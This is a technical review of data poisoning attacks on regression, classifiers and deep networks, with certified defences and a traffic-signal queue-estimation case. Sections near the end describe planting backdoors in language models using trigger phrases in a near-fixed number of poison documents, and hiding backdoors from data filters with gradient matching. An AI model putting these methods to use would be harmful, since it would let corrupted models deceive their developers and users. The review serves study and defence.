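They tested both formulations on eight datasets, using 30% of each for training and the rest for testing. They set the number of poisoned points to 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the number of clean training points, alternated the poisoned points' labels between the two classes, and kept λ at 1 throughout. To measure the damage, they ran a local solver on the first single-level problem from five random starting points and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. To find upper bounds, they ran the solver SCIP for an hour per case on one of those splits.

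The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points. Its last three columns cover the 5% budget and compare the clean-data loss under the best attack found with the lowest proven ceiling.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost, 5% budget | Accuracy lost, 20% budget | Loss, best attack | Loss, proven ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast tumours) | 1.4 | 9.9 | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62.0% |
| Smarket (stock index) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4.2% |
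| fgl (glass fragments) | 1.5 | 17.1 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 9.0% |
| College | 14.4 | 18.5 | 102.5 | 126.1 | 23.1% |
| OJ (juice brands) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 150.4 | 180.4 | 19.9% |
| Banknote (forgeries) | 13.2 | 28.7 | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18.4% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 9.9 | 52.9 | 62.5 | 18.3% |
| Spambase (email) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6.0% |

Accuracy fell most on Banknote. On Spambase it fell by 26 points, nearly all of that at the smallest budget. The model's loss on Spambase kept rising at larger budgets, from about 908 to 998 on average, so the attack was still making predictions worse without changing many of the final classifications. Accuracy on Smarket hardly changed because the clean model was right only 51% of the time and had little accuracy to lose.

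None of the 128 one-hour runs proved an attack optimal. Across all budgets, the new formulation left gaps of 4.2% to 78.3%. On the original single-level problem, the solver never improved on the solver-free baseline, which left gaps of up to 227%. The new formulation cut the gap by a median factor of 1.6, but helped less as the budget grew.

A gap may mean that the attack is weak, that the ceiling is too high, or both. Different formulations often reached almost the same loss, which suggests that the attacks are close to the worst possible but does not prove it. For Spambase at the 5% budget, the ceiling is already informative, because no attack of this kind can raise the loss more than 6% above the one found. For Biopsy, a defender would have to plan for a loss up to 62% above the one found.

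The ceilings apply only to the loss on the training data, not directly to accuracy on new cases. They also assume alternating labels, so an attacker who could choose the labels might exceed them. They still hold for attackers limited to realistic values, because they allow for impossible ones too, such as fractions of a score that only takes whole numbers. Attacking also took far less time than certifying. The local solver took under a second on average for every dataset except Spambase, where it took from 8 to 68 seconds.

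### Categories and kinks

Features such as a house's neighbourhood have no meaningful values between categories, and earlier attacks on regression either left them unchanged or treated them as numbers and rounded the result. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose their categories exactly. Ridge regression is linear regression with a squared penalty on the coefficients. Each category becomes a variable that is 0 or 1, and exactly one per feature must be 1. This makes the upper level a mixed-integer problem, in which some unknowns are continuous and others must be whole numbers.

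The learner's problem is still convex, so the researchers could again replace it with its zero-gradient conditions. The commercial solver Gurobi found the global optimum only for toy cases, with one poisoned point and at most two features of each type. With three poisoned points it made slow progress, and on datasets of the usual size it did not get past the first relaxation.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore used a heuristic. It optimises the numerical features locally in batches, then switches each poisoned point's categories to those with the highest or lowest coefficients, whichever pushes the prediction further from the response. On a house-price dataset with 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, this raised the mean squared error on the training data by 5 to 9% more than the best earlier attack. With the regularisation parameter set to 0.1, the average improvement was between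 22 and 36%. Anyone who had taken the earlier attack as the worst case would have underestimated the damage by at least that much. The researchers say they don't know how close their attack is to the optimum, and leave upper bounds for future work.

Another difficulty arises when the learner's objective has kinks. The elastic net, a common form of regression, penalises the absolute values of the coefficients as well as their squares, and the absolute value has no derivative at zero. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset (2026) smooth the lower level by adding a small squared penalty and replacing the kinked function with its Moreau envelope, a smooth approximation. For |x|, the envelope is a parabola near zero and a straight line further out. The algorithm computes gradients at several nearby points, uses them to choose a step, and gradually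 reduces the smoothing.

In Solla and Royset's poisoning test, the attacker could change the responses of 100 training examples, but the total change was limited to about 3% of the size of the responses. Averaged over five artificial datasets, the attack roughly doubled the error on validation data, from 8.48 to about 17, while the best of 2,000 random changes raised it only to 11.3. The method converges to stationary points, where no small change improves the result to first order, so it gives no upper bound on the damage an attack could do. Some stationary points are also poor solutions. When Solla and Royset used a version of the method to tune an elastic net, it occasionally stopped at a result more than 20% worse than one found by a simple grid search.

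### What the hardness results imply

*Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020) describes bi-level poisoning problems as strongly NP-hard, citing a textbook by Jonathan Bard. "Strongly" means the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small. A method that solved every bi-level problem efficiently would also solve many other problems for which no efficient method is known.

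This class of problems is hard as a whole, but some of its members are easy. For example, a formula solves the lower level of the three-point line. The standard hardness proofs also use lower levels with constraints, which ridge and logistic regression don't have, so the proofs don't settle whether the worst attack on those two models is hard to find. An hour without a certificate from SCIP doesn't settle it either, because someone may still find a better relaxation.

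Solla and Royset cite a 2024 result that finding even a stationary point can be intractable, and they discuss it in connection with lower levels that are convex but not strongly convex. A squared penalty makes the learner's problem strongly convex, which removes this particular difficulty.

The hardness of finding the worst attack hinders a defender who wants a guarantee, but gives them little protection. An attacker doesn't need the worst attack, and the local solver found damaging ones in seconds.

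### Letting the penalty respond

A larger λ restricts the coefficients to a smaller range, which suggests regularisation should limit the damage. Earlier work had found regularised classifiers very vulnerable, but it kept λ fixed during the attack. In practice, a learner often chooses the λ that works best on separate validation data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues included this choice in the problem. The learner picks λ to minimise the validation loss, the attacker picks the poisoned points to maximise it, and both have to anticipate the coefficients that training will produce.

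The experiments tested logistic regression on three image tasks, each with 512 training images and up to 85 poisoned ones. If λ was very small, or tuned once on clean data and then fixed, the test error rose sharply. A very large λ kept the error stable, but made the model noticeably less accurate without an attack. When the learner could adjust λ, it chose larger values as the number of poisoned points grew. The error rose moderately and then levelled off, and the model was as accurate on clean data as the one tuned without an attack.

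The losses in the November 2026 experiments may overstate the danger to a learner that retunes its penalty. The experiments used λ = 1 for every dataset and budget. The learner's loss was a sum over all the points, so the penalty had relatively less effect on large datasets such as Spambase.

This protection, however, requires a small validation set that the attacker cannot alter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that such data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with enough of it could train on it alone. The 2020 experiments searched for attacks with gradient methods, so a better search might find attacks that a flexible λ resists less well.

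### Certified defences

Koh and his co-authors had already worked on upper bounds. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered a defender who first removes outliers and then trains on what remains. The idea behind their bound is simple. Leaving the penalty aside, suppose the trained parameters are θ∗ and take any other parameters θ. Then

clean loss at θ∗ ≤ total loss at θ∗ ≤ total loss at θ ≤ clean loss at θ + q × M(θ),

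where M(θ) is the largest loss at θ of any point that the outlier filter would let through. The first step holds because losses are never negative, and the second because training minimises the total. Each θ therefore gives a ceiling on the damage, and the defender can look for the lowest one without knowing what the attacker will do. The N log 2 bound is the same argument with every coefficient set to zero.

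To turn this into a statement about errors on new data, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the dataset is large enough for training and test losses to be close, and that outliers among the genuine points have little effect on the model. The second assumption matters because the filter may remove some genuine points that the calculation treats as still present. A small or very irregular dataset could violate either assumption, so they call their bounds approximate.

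The method also produces a candidate attack, which often nearly matches the bound. Two image datasets were resilient even with a simple defence, but on a set of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data could raise the test error from 12% to 23%. The certificate doesn't cover every filter, and Koh and colleagues left open whether it could include defences that, like TRIM, discard high-loss points.

### Attacks that avoid the filters

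Defences that remove points with large errors work best against an attacker who makes no effort to hide. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave the attacker a second aim. The upper level now maximises

α × (validation error) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection),

where α lies between 0 and 1. To measure the risk, the attacker takes the clean regression line and shifts it up and down by σ, the typical scatter of genuine points around it. The risk is the product of the poisoned points' losses relative to the two shifted lines. For a single point at a vertical distance r from the clean line, and ignoring regularisation, this is proportional to (r² − σ²)². It is zero at one σ above or below the line and grows quickly further out. A low α therefore draws the poisoned points to the edge of the normal scatter,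 where each one looks like ordinary noise.

The attacker knew the model and the data but not the defence. When α was 0.1, most defences made linear regression on four real datasets less accurate than having no defence. When α was 1, so that the attack ignored detection, some defences helped, but only while the poisoned share was below about 15%. Stealth weakens the attack, so a defence that reduces accuracy at α = 0.1 is increasing an error that is smaller than at α = 1.

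TRIM fails because it assumes that poisoned points have larger errors than genuine ones. Enough poison pulls the fitted line so close to the poisoned points that the genuine points have the larger errors, and TRIM throws those out instead. In an artificial example, this began when about 24% of the points were poisoned, even though the researchers had given TRIM the exact number. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that such a large share is realistic for sensors, because many devices come from the same few suppliers and have the same vulnerabilities.

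Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which puts a range of uncertainty around each prediction, and rejects points too far outside that range. Poisoned data widen the range, so the filter is less likely to discard genuine points. The defender also doesn't have to guess how many points are poisoned. BayesClean beat most other defences once the poisoned share passed 20 to 30%, and was competitive below that. But the evidence for it is of the same kind as the evidence for TRIM in 2018. The attacks in these tests weren't designed to defeat BayesClean, and there is no proven limit on the damage an attack could do.

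## Optimising poisoned data through the training of a deep network

The attacks on support vector machines and regression models rely on the learner solving its training problem almost exactly, and most also rely on that problem having only one solution. A deep network, which passes its input through many layers of adjustable weights, usually meets neither condition. Its training starts from random weights. Each step draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch and moves the weights a short way against the gradient. Training stops after a set number of epochs (passes through the data), usually before reaching an exact minimum.

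The loss of a deep network is also non-convex, so it can have many minima. The minimum that training approaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches, both of which come from a random number generator. Training the same network on the same data with different random seeds will produce different weights, and the resulting networks may classify the same image differently. An attacker can know all the data and the full training program without knowing the seed.

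The exact implicit gradient is hard to use here because training that stops early leaves the slope of the loss only roughly zero, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that the memory needed to store the Hessian also grows with the square of the number of parameters. One network in their experiments had more than 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian would have had about 200 billion entries. Iterative methods can avoid building the whole matrix, but they still need the learner to have trained to high precision.

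### When training has more than one solution

Suppose a learner fits a number t to a measurement x by minimising (t² − x)². If x = 1, then t = 1 and t = −1 both fit perfectly. The true measurement is 0.25, but an attacker who wants t to be as large as possible can report any x from 0 to 1.

On the optimistic reading, the learner always settles on the solution the attacker prefers, t = √x, so the best report is x = 1, which gives t = 1. On the pessimistic reading, the learner always settles on t = −√x, so the best report is x = 0, which gives t = 0. The two readings therefore differ in both the attacker's gain and the best data to send. An attacker who trusts the optimistic reading and reports x = 1 may get t = −1, which is worse than anything the true measurement could have produced.

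In practice, gradient descent with small steps converges to √x from a positive start and to −√x from a negative one. If three quarters of the random starts are positive, the average result is √x/2, so x = 1 is the best report on average, even though it backfires a quarter of the time. For someone attacking a deep network, this average over seeds is usually a better guide than either extreme, because the seed is unrelated to the attacker's aims. A defender who wants an upper bound on the damage still needs the optimistic reading, which assumes the seed that suits the attacker best.

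The pessimistic reading is harder to compute. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) describes it as a problem with three levels, because it adds the task of finding which of the learner's solutions is worst for the attacker. A best attack may not exist. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee one, including that every solution must have close counterparts when the data change slightly. This condition fails when two minima tie at only one value of x, because even the smallest change leaves just one of them as the solution. If the attacker needs x to be above the tie but wants it as low as possible, no value is best, because a slightly lower one is always available.

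Most researchers avoid the problem of multiple lower-level solutions. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) notes that the model with a unique lower-level solution has become especially popular in machine learning, and that the pessimistic reading has received less attention than the optimistic one. Solla and Royset adopt the optimistic reading for lower-level problems that may not be strongly convex. Muñoz-González and colleagues evaluate the attack at whichever solution training finds.

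### Differentiating backwards through training

An attacker who can't use the conditions at the minimum can differentiate through the training steps, which is called unrolling. The earlier one-parameter learner has loss (t − x)²/2 + t²/2, and the exact derivative of its trained t with respect to x is 0.5. With a step size of 0.25, each training step replaces t by 0.5t + 0.25x. Starting from t = 0, the first step gives 0.25x and the second gives 0.375x. The derivative is 0.375 after two steps, three quarters of the exact value, and 0.484 after five.

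For a large model, the attacker works backwards from the last training step. In the two-step example, the last step contributes 0.25 directly. The first step also contributes 0.25, which the last step halves to 0.125, so the total is again 0.375. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every pixel of every poisoned image, in time proportional to the number of training steps. This method requires storing the weights from every step, which takes a lot of memory, but it doesn't require an exact minimum or an inverse Hessian.

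Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this memory use by running training in reverse. Their back-gradient method starts from the final weights and recovers the earlier ones by adding back each step. The reversed step given in their paper uses the gradient at the later weights, so it is only approximate. With x = 1, the weight in the example moves from 0.25 to 0.375 in the second step, and reversing that step gives 0.3125 instead of 0.25. Smaller steps reduce the error.

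The method worked on small models. It raised the error of a network with ten hidden units, trained on 100 emails, to as much as 25% when the attacker controlled 15% of the data. But ten poisoned digits added to 1,000 training images had no significant effect on a deep network with 450,000 parameters, while the same kind of attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. The researchers cautiously suggested that deep networks might be more resilient.

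Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, found a way to poison deep networks trained from scratch without changing any labels. They unrolled only two training steps at a time, whereas a full run in their setting would have taken about 100,000. Poisons designed on a single surrogate network fitted that network's current weights and failed on new ones. The attack therefore averaged the attacker's loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training and restarted each one from new random weights when it finished, which in effect optimised the average loss over random seeds.

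In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues altered pictures of dogs so that the trained network would classify one particular picture of a bird as a dog. No pixel could change by more than 8 levels out of 255, apart from a slight shift in colour. Altering 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the type of network and the pair of classes. For each pair, they tested ten target images and trained six networks with different seeds per image. The feature-collision shortcut never succeeded in the same test.

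Looking only two steps ahead loses accuracy, since a poisoned image may have effects that appear much later. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, as it does in the one-parameter example. They also argue that a short horizon helps the poisons work on new networks. The attack still had to keep training its 24 surrogates and took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for CIFAR-10. The computation required would rise steeply with larger datasets.

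### Matching gradients

If an attacker could add the target image to the training data with the wrong label, ordinary training would teach the network to misclassify it. A clean-label attacker can't add mislabelled images, but can try to imitate their effect. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) altered correctly labelled images so that training on them moved the network's weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would have.

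The attacker first trains or downloads a clean network and keeps its weights fixed. They compute the gradient of the loss on the target image with the wrong label, then adjust the poisoned images until the sum of their gradients points in the same direction. The attacker measures agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack ignores the gradients' lengths because these vary greatly during training.

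Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients of the victim's and attacker's losses stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step the victim takes also reduces the attacker's loss. The attack only aligns the gradients at one set of weights, and the victim's network will pass through many others. But in a test on CIFAR-10, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while it was negative for training on clean data.

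This method saves a lot of time because it never unrolls training and only needs gradients for the poisoned images and the target. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Their method took less than four GPU-hours. Altering 0.05% of the images produced the chosen error in 80% of attempts against one common network. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against a deeper network, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison.

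The poisons were less reliable when the victim used a different kind of network. On a standard benchmark with a tighter limit on pixel changes, poisons made with ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against new copies of that network, but only 8% of the time against VGG11. Including VGG11 among the surrogates raised success against it to 35%. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, as many engineers routinely do, also cut success from 100% to 32.5%. Building the same operations into the attack brought success back up to 91%.

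Filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing, because the poisoned images were spread out like clean ones. Differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence, reduced the attack's success rate. But getting it below 15% lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, a loss that few users would accept.

### Finding a bad model first

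MetaPoison and gradient matching were built mainly to change a network's answer for one image. By 2022, the best attacks aimed at lowering a deep network's accuracy on all inputs had achieved only small reductions. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) splits this task into two steps. The attacker first looks for parameters that give low accuracy by changing the weights of a trained network directly, without any poisoned data. The second step, Gradient Cancelling, looks for poisoned data that would keep the network at those parameters.

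Let g be the average gradient of the clean data at the bad parameters, h the average gradient of the poisoned data there, and r the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The attacker adjusts the poisoned points to make ‖g + rh‖ as small as possible. If it reaches zero, the gradient of the full data is zero at the bad parameters, so gradient descent stays there if it reaches them. The attacker computes g once and never has to retrain the network during the search, which saves time and memory.

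For some models, a small amount of poisoned data can't produce the target weights, however the attacker chooses it. In logistic regression, the scalar product of the target weights with a poisoned point's gradient can't fall below about −0.28, however extreme the point. If the same product averages 0.14 over the clean data, the attacker needs at least one poisoned point for every two clean ones. Least-squares regression has no such threshold if the features are unbounded. For deep networks, Lu and colleagues proved that a poisoned share below a similar threshold is too small, but not that a share above it is enough.

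Gradient Cancelling also replaces the lower level with a weaker condition, a zero gradient. This does not guarantee a minimum, and training from random weights may reach a different point. The researchers therefore retrained every network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, with three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, accuracy fell 13.7 percentage points from 95%, compared with 6.0 points for an adapted version of gradient matching. The model the attack was meant to produce was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean one, but the researchers estimated that reaching it would take more poisoned images than clean ones.

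### Gradients through a whole training run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) returned to unrolling, but differentiated through the entire training run. They call the derivative of some property of the finished model with respect to a choice made before training a metagradient. A poisoning attack uses the metagradient of the validation loss with respect to the content of the poisoned examples.

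The backward pass needs the state of training at every step, from last to first. The 2017 attack recovered these states by reversing the steps. Engstrom and colleagues decided against this because ordinary gradient descent isn't exactly reversible, and trying to reverse it causes numerical errors. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

Suppose training passes through 1,024 states. REPLAY can divide them into 32 segments and save only the first state of each. It then reruns the last segment to recover its 32 states, works backwards through them, deletes them and moves to the previous segment. It never holds more than 64 states in memory, and the recomputation adds up to about two training runs. Repeatedly halving the sequence would need only about 20 states in memory but about ten training runs. The replayed steps must match the original ones, so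 the attacker fixes the order of the data and every other source of randomness within a run.

The resulting gradient is exact, apart from rounding, but it can still be useless. With ordinary training procedures, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values, and the metagradients generally didn't help improve the data. A very small change to a training image can greatly alter the course of training. When this happens, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the effect of moving even a short distance from it.

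They therefore looked for training procedures that respond more steadily to changes in the data, and they call such procedures metasmooth. To test a procedure, they train a network three times: on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far. They then check whether each weight keeps moving in the same direction. A weight that goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.3 counts in favour of the procedure, and one that goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 0.9 counts against it. The score, which lies between −1 and 1, is an average over all the weights that gives more importance to those that change most overall.

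A few changes to the network made a large difference, including making the layers wider, normalising signals before each non-linear step instead of after it, scaling down the final output, and summarising patches of the image by their average instead of their maximum. The most metasmooth procedures were nearly as accurate as the best ordinary ones, and the attack worked much better on them. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that methods for non-smooth problems might one day make these changes unnecessary, and some transport researchers similarly hope to extend semi-derivatives to deep models.

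### The CIFAR-10 test

Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%. At each step of the attack, the researchers trained a new network from random weights on reshuffled data, including the current poisoned images. They used REPLAY to compute the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images, then moved the poisoned data a fixed amount in the direction that increased the loss. Varying the initial weights and data order presumably discouraged poisons that worked for only one run.

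Accuracy on the test images fell from 92.4% to 78%, nearly tripling the error rate. The deep network was then less accurate than a single-layer network trained on clean data, which reaches 83%. Gradient Cancelling, given the same budget, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

This last figure is far below the 13.7 points that Lu and colleagues reported. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their rule that every poisoned image must have pixel values within the valid range, a limit the earlier attack could exceed. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. When Lu and colleagues limited their poisoned digits to the range of the clean ones, with three poisoned images per 100 clean, the attack kept about half to three fifths of its effect. The two CIFAR-10 tests also used different networks, and one replaced images while the other added them. The 2025 comparison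 is therefore good evidence about attacks with valid images at this budget, but weaker evidence about Gradient Cancelling in general.

The attack requires extensive access. The attacker knows the whole training set and the training procedure, has validation images from the same source, and can alter 1,000 examples. Only the test set is hidden from them. Unlike MetaPoison and gradient matching, the attack doesn't require the altered images to stay close to the originals, so a person looking through the data might notice something wrong.

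A real attacker can't make the victim adopt a metasmooth procedure, so Engstrom and colleagues also put the same poisoned images into the training set of a corresponding network with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a loss of 10.2 points compared with 14.4 under the metasmooth procedure. The poisons thus kept most of their effect, although the two procedures were still closely related. The result doesn't show that the poisons would work on a very different network, or when the attacker knows only part of the data.

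Each step of the attack takes several times as much computation as training the network once. Differentiating a training step takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass in ordinary training, and the software for it is less developed. This is practical for a small image classifier. The researchers also used metagradients to choose training data for a language model with two billion parameters, so the calculation is feasible for much larger models, but they did not try to poison one.

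### Backdoors without optimisation

Some attacks on much larger models do not need this optimisation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models using documents that anyone could write. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

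The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest model had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double this ratio. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models in total.

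The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 already meant noticeable gibberish, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

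When Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed again changed little as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, the evidence covers only simple backdoors and models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after a trigger.

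Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives all the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows poisoned models through several stages of that training. When given ordinary requests for computer commands, no model of any size produced the attacker's output after any of the later stages. Such requests therefore can't show whether a model still has its backdoor, since a model that had lost it would behave the same way.

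### Which attacks need optimisation

A backdoor is easy to plant because the attacker can write both the trigger and the desired response into the data. Clean data rarely contain the trigger, so they rarely contradict the false examples. Zhao and colleagues point out that deep networks can also memorise unusual examples without performing noticeably worse on other inputs.

An attacker who can't show the model a trigger later, and can't change labels, needs a more indirect method. Optimisation is why MetaPoison outperformed feature collision on networks trained from scratch. It matters even more when the goal is to lower accuracy in general, because thousands of clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. In the 2017 test on logistic regression, random label flips raised the error only from 2% to 2.1%, less than a twentieth of the increase from optimised points. Engstrom and colleagues consider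 lowering general accuracy strictly harder than planting a backdoor or changing the answer for a chosen image.

Optimisation can also hide a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' documents contain the trigger and the gibberish in plain text, so a filter could search for either. *Winter Soldier* (2025) instead uses gradient matching to craft, for each secret prompt, 64 poisoned passages meant to teach a language model the secret response. Its experiments tested the passages on newly trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt and its response never appear together in the training data, so a search for the pair would find nothing.

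## Attacking a queue-length estimate at a traffic signal

An attacker on a deep network has trouble predicting which of many solutions training will reach. Traffic engineers often use much smaller models with a single best fit, but they may restrict the parameters to physically sensible values. These restrictions create a different difficulty, because a small change in the data can move the fitted parameters while the opposite change does not. *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops an attack that accounts for these restrictions and tests it on a model that estimates the queue at a traffic light. Some of the same researchers wrote the survey of transport attacks. Another, the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, co-wrote the 2009 textbook that contains the attack's central theorem.

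### From travel times to a queue

The model uses reports from vehicles that pass two points, one before the signal and one after it. Each vehicle reports when it passed the first point and how long it took to reach the second. The software calculates each vehicle's delay, groups the vehicles by signal cycle and fits a straight line to the delays in each cycle. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* (Wang, 2023), a dissertation that covers the same experiment, describes this calculation.

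A vehicle that arrives just as the light turns red waits longest. Later arrivals wait less, so within a cycle the delay d falls roughly in a straight line as the arrival time t increases:

d = b + wt.

The slope w is negative, and the intercept b is the delay at time zero. The line reaches zero at t = −b/w, which is when an arriving vehicle would no longer have to queue. If vehicles arrive at a steady rate, the number that joined the queue before then is proportional to −b/w, so this value indicates the length of the queue.

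Suppose the light turns red at time 0 and stays red for 40 seconds. A vehicle arrives every 10 seconds, and once the light is green, one leaves every 2 seconds. The vehicles that arrive at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds leave at 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48 seconds, so their delays are 40, 32, 24, 16 and 8 seconds. These delays lie on the line d = 40 − 0.8t, where t is the arrival time. The line reaches zero at 50 seconds, so five vehicles queue. The slope also depends on how fast the queue clears, and would be −0.7 if vehicles left every 3 seconds.

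An attacker who wants the queue to look longer can alter one vehicle's delay by 5 seconds:

| Change | Fitted slope | Queue estimate (−b/w) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | 50.0 s |
| Raise the last vehicle's delay | −0.7 | 55.7 s |
| Lower the first vehicle's delay | −0.7 | 52.9 s |
| Raise the middle vehicle's delay | −0.8 | 51.3 s |

Raising the last delay flattens and lifts the line, and both effects push the zero point later. Lowering the first delay flattens the line by the same amount but also lowers it, which cancels part of the gain. Changing the middle vehicle's delay has no effect on the slope, and a change of 5 seconds would mean that it left the junction after the vehicle behind it, which is implausible on a single lane.

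### The attack as a bi-level problem

Wang and colleagues let the attacker alter both arrival times and delays. Write x for all of these numbers, with bars for values from the clean data and hats for values from the altered data. The attacker's problem is to

maximise (b̂/ŵ − b̄/w̄)²

subject to

|x − x̄| ≤ ε,

tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁ ≥ h, and

(tᵢ + dᵢ) − (tᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ₋₁) ≥ h,

where (ŵ, b̂) minimises (1/2n) Σ (b + wtᵢ − dᵢ)² subject to ρ₁ ≤ w ≤ ρ₂.

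The first constraint is the perturbation budget. The next two require each vehicle to pass both points at least h seconds after the one ahead, where h is the minimum headway (the shortest plausible gap between vehicles). They stop the attacker from inventing a car that overtakes or drives through another. These two constraints can be looser on roads with several lanes, where overtaking is possible.

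The lower level is the engineer's least-squares fit to the n reporting vehicles, with the slope bounded on each side by ρ₁ and ρ₂ so that the implied rate at which the queue clears stays believable.

The published equation contains two misprints. It begins with "min", although the text describes an attacker who maximises the deviation, and Wang's dissertation prints "max". It also reverses the headway inequalities, which the paper's appendix gives correctly.

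The software solves the lower-level problem again in every signal cycle, using live data. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to a stored training set, but has to insert false data before the software fits the line.

### Why the ordinary gradient fails

The implicit gradient is derived by assuming that the slope of the learner's loss is zero at the minimum, which it may not be when the learner's parameters have bounds. Suppose the engineer in the example assumes that a queue never clears more slowly than one vehicle every 2.5 seconds, so the line's slope can be at most −0.75. After the attacker raises the last vehicle's delay by 5 seconds, the best-fitting slope would be −0.7, but the bound keeps it at −0.75. The line becomes d = 40 − 0.75t, and the estimate is 53.3 seconds instead of 55.7.

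The slope is now at its bound and can't rise any further, so lowering the first vehicle's delay by 1 second moves the whole line down and reduces the estimate by about 0.3 seconds. An attacker who ignores the bound would expect a gain of about 0.8 seconds, because the change would flatten an unrestricted line further. Raising a delay by 1 second would lift the line and add about 0.3 seconds, and while the slope stays at its bound, the choice of vehicle doesn't matter.

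The attacker could still get a correct gradient here by holding the slope at −0.75 and differentiating only the intercept. The gradient is undefined only where the bound just starts to take effect. There, a change that would flatten the line leaves the slope at −0.75, while the opposite change makes it steeper.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, a follow-up by the same group, illustrate this with a problem small enough to solve by hand. The attacker chooses x between −1 and 1 to maximise x + 2y. The learner chooses the smallest y that is at least x and at least −x, which is y = |x|. The attacker's objective is therefore

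G(x) = x + 2|x|.

If the clean data are at x = 0, moving right increases G by 3 per unit and moving left increases it by 1 per unit. G has no derivative at zero, because a differentiable function would change at equal and opposite rates in the two directions. An attacker who can compare the two one-sided rates will move right and reach G = 3 at x = 1, whereas moving left would reach only G = 1 at x = −1.

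The comparison is still local. From x = −0.1, moving right reduces G at first, so a search that always takes the best immediate direction moves left and ends at G = 1.

### Lipschitz continuity and the semi-derivative

To use one-sided rates, the attacker needs the learner's response to be reasonably steady. Let θ∗(x) be the fitted parameters for data x. The solution is Lipschitz continuous around the clean data x̄ if, for some fixed number K,

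|θ∗(x) − θ∗(x̄)| ≤ K|x − x̄|

for all x close to x̄. (Mathematicians usually require the same inequality between every pair of points nearby.) The function |x| meets this condition with K = 1 despite its kink. The function √x doesn't meet it at zero. Moving x from 0 to 0.0001 changes the square root by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio keeps growing as the change in x gets smaller.

The semi-derivative is the one-sided rate of change in a chosen direction Δx:

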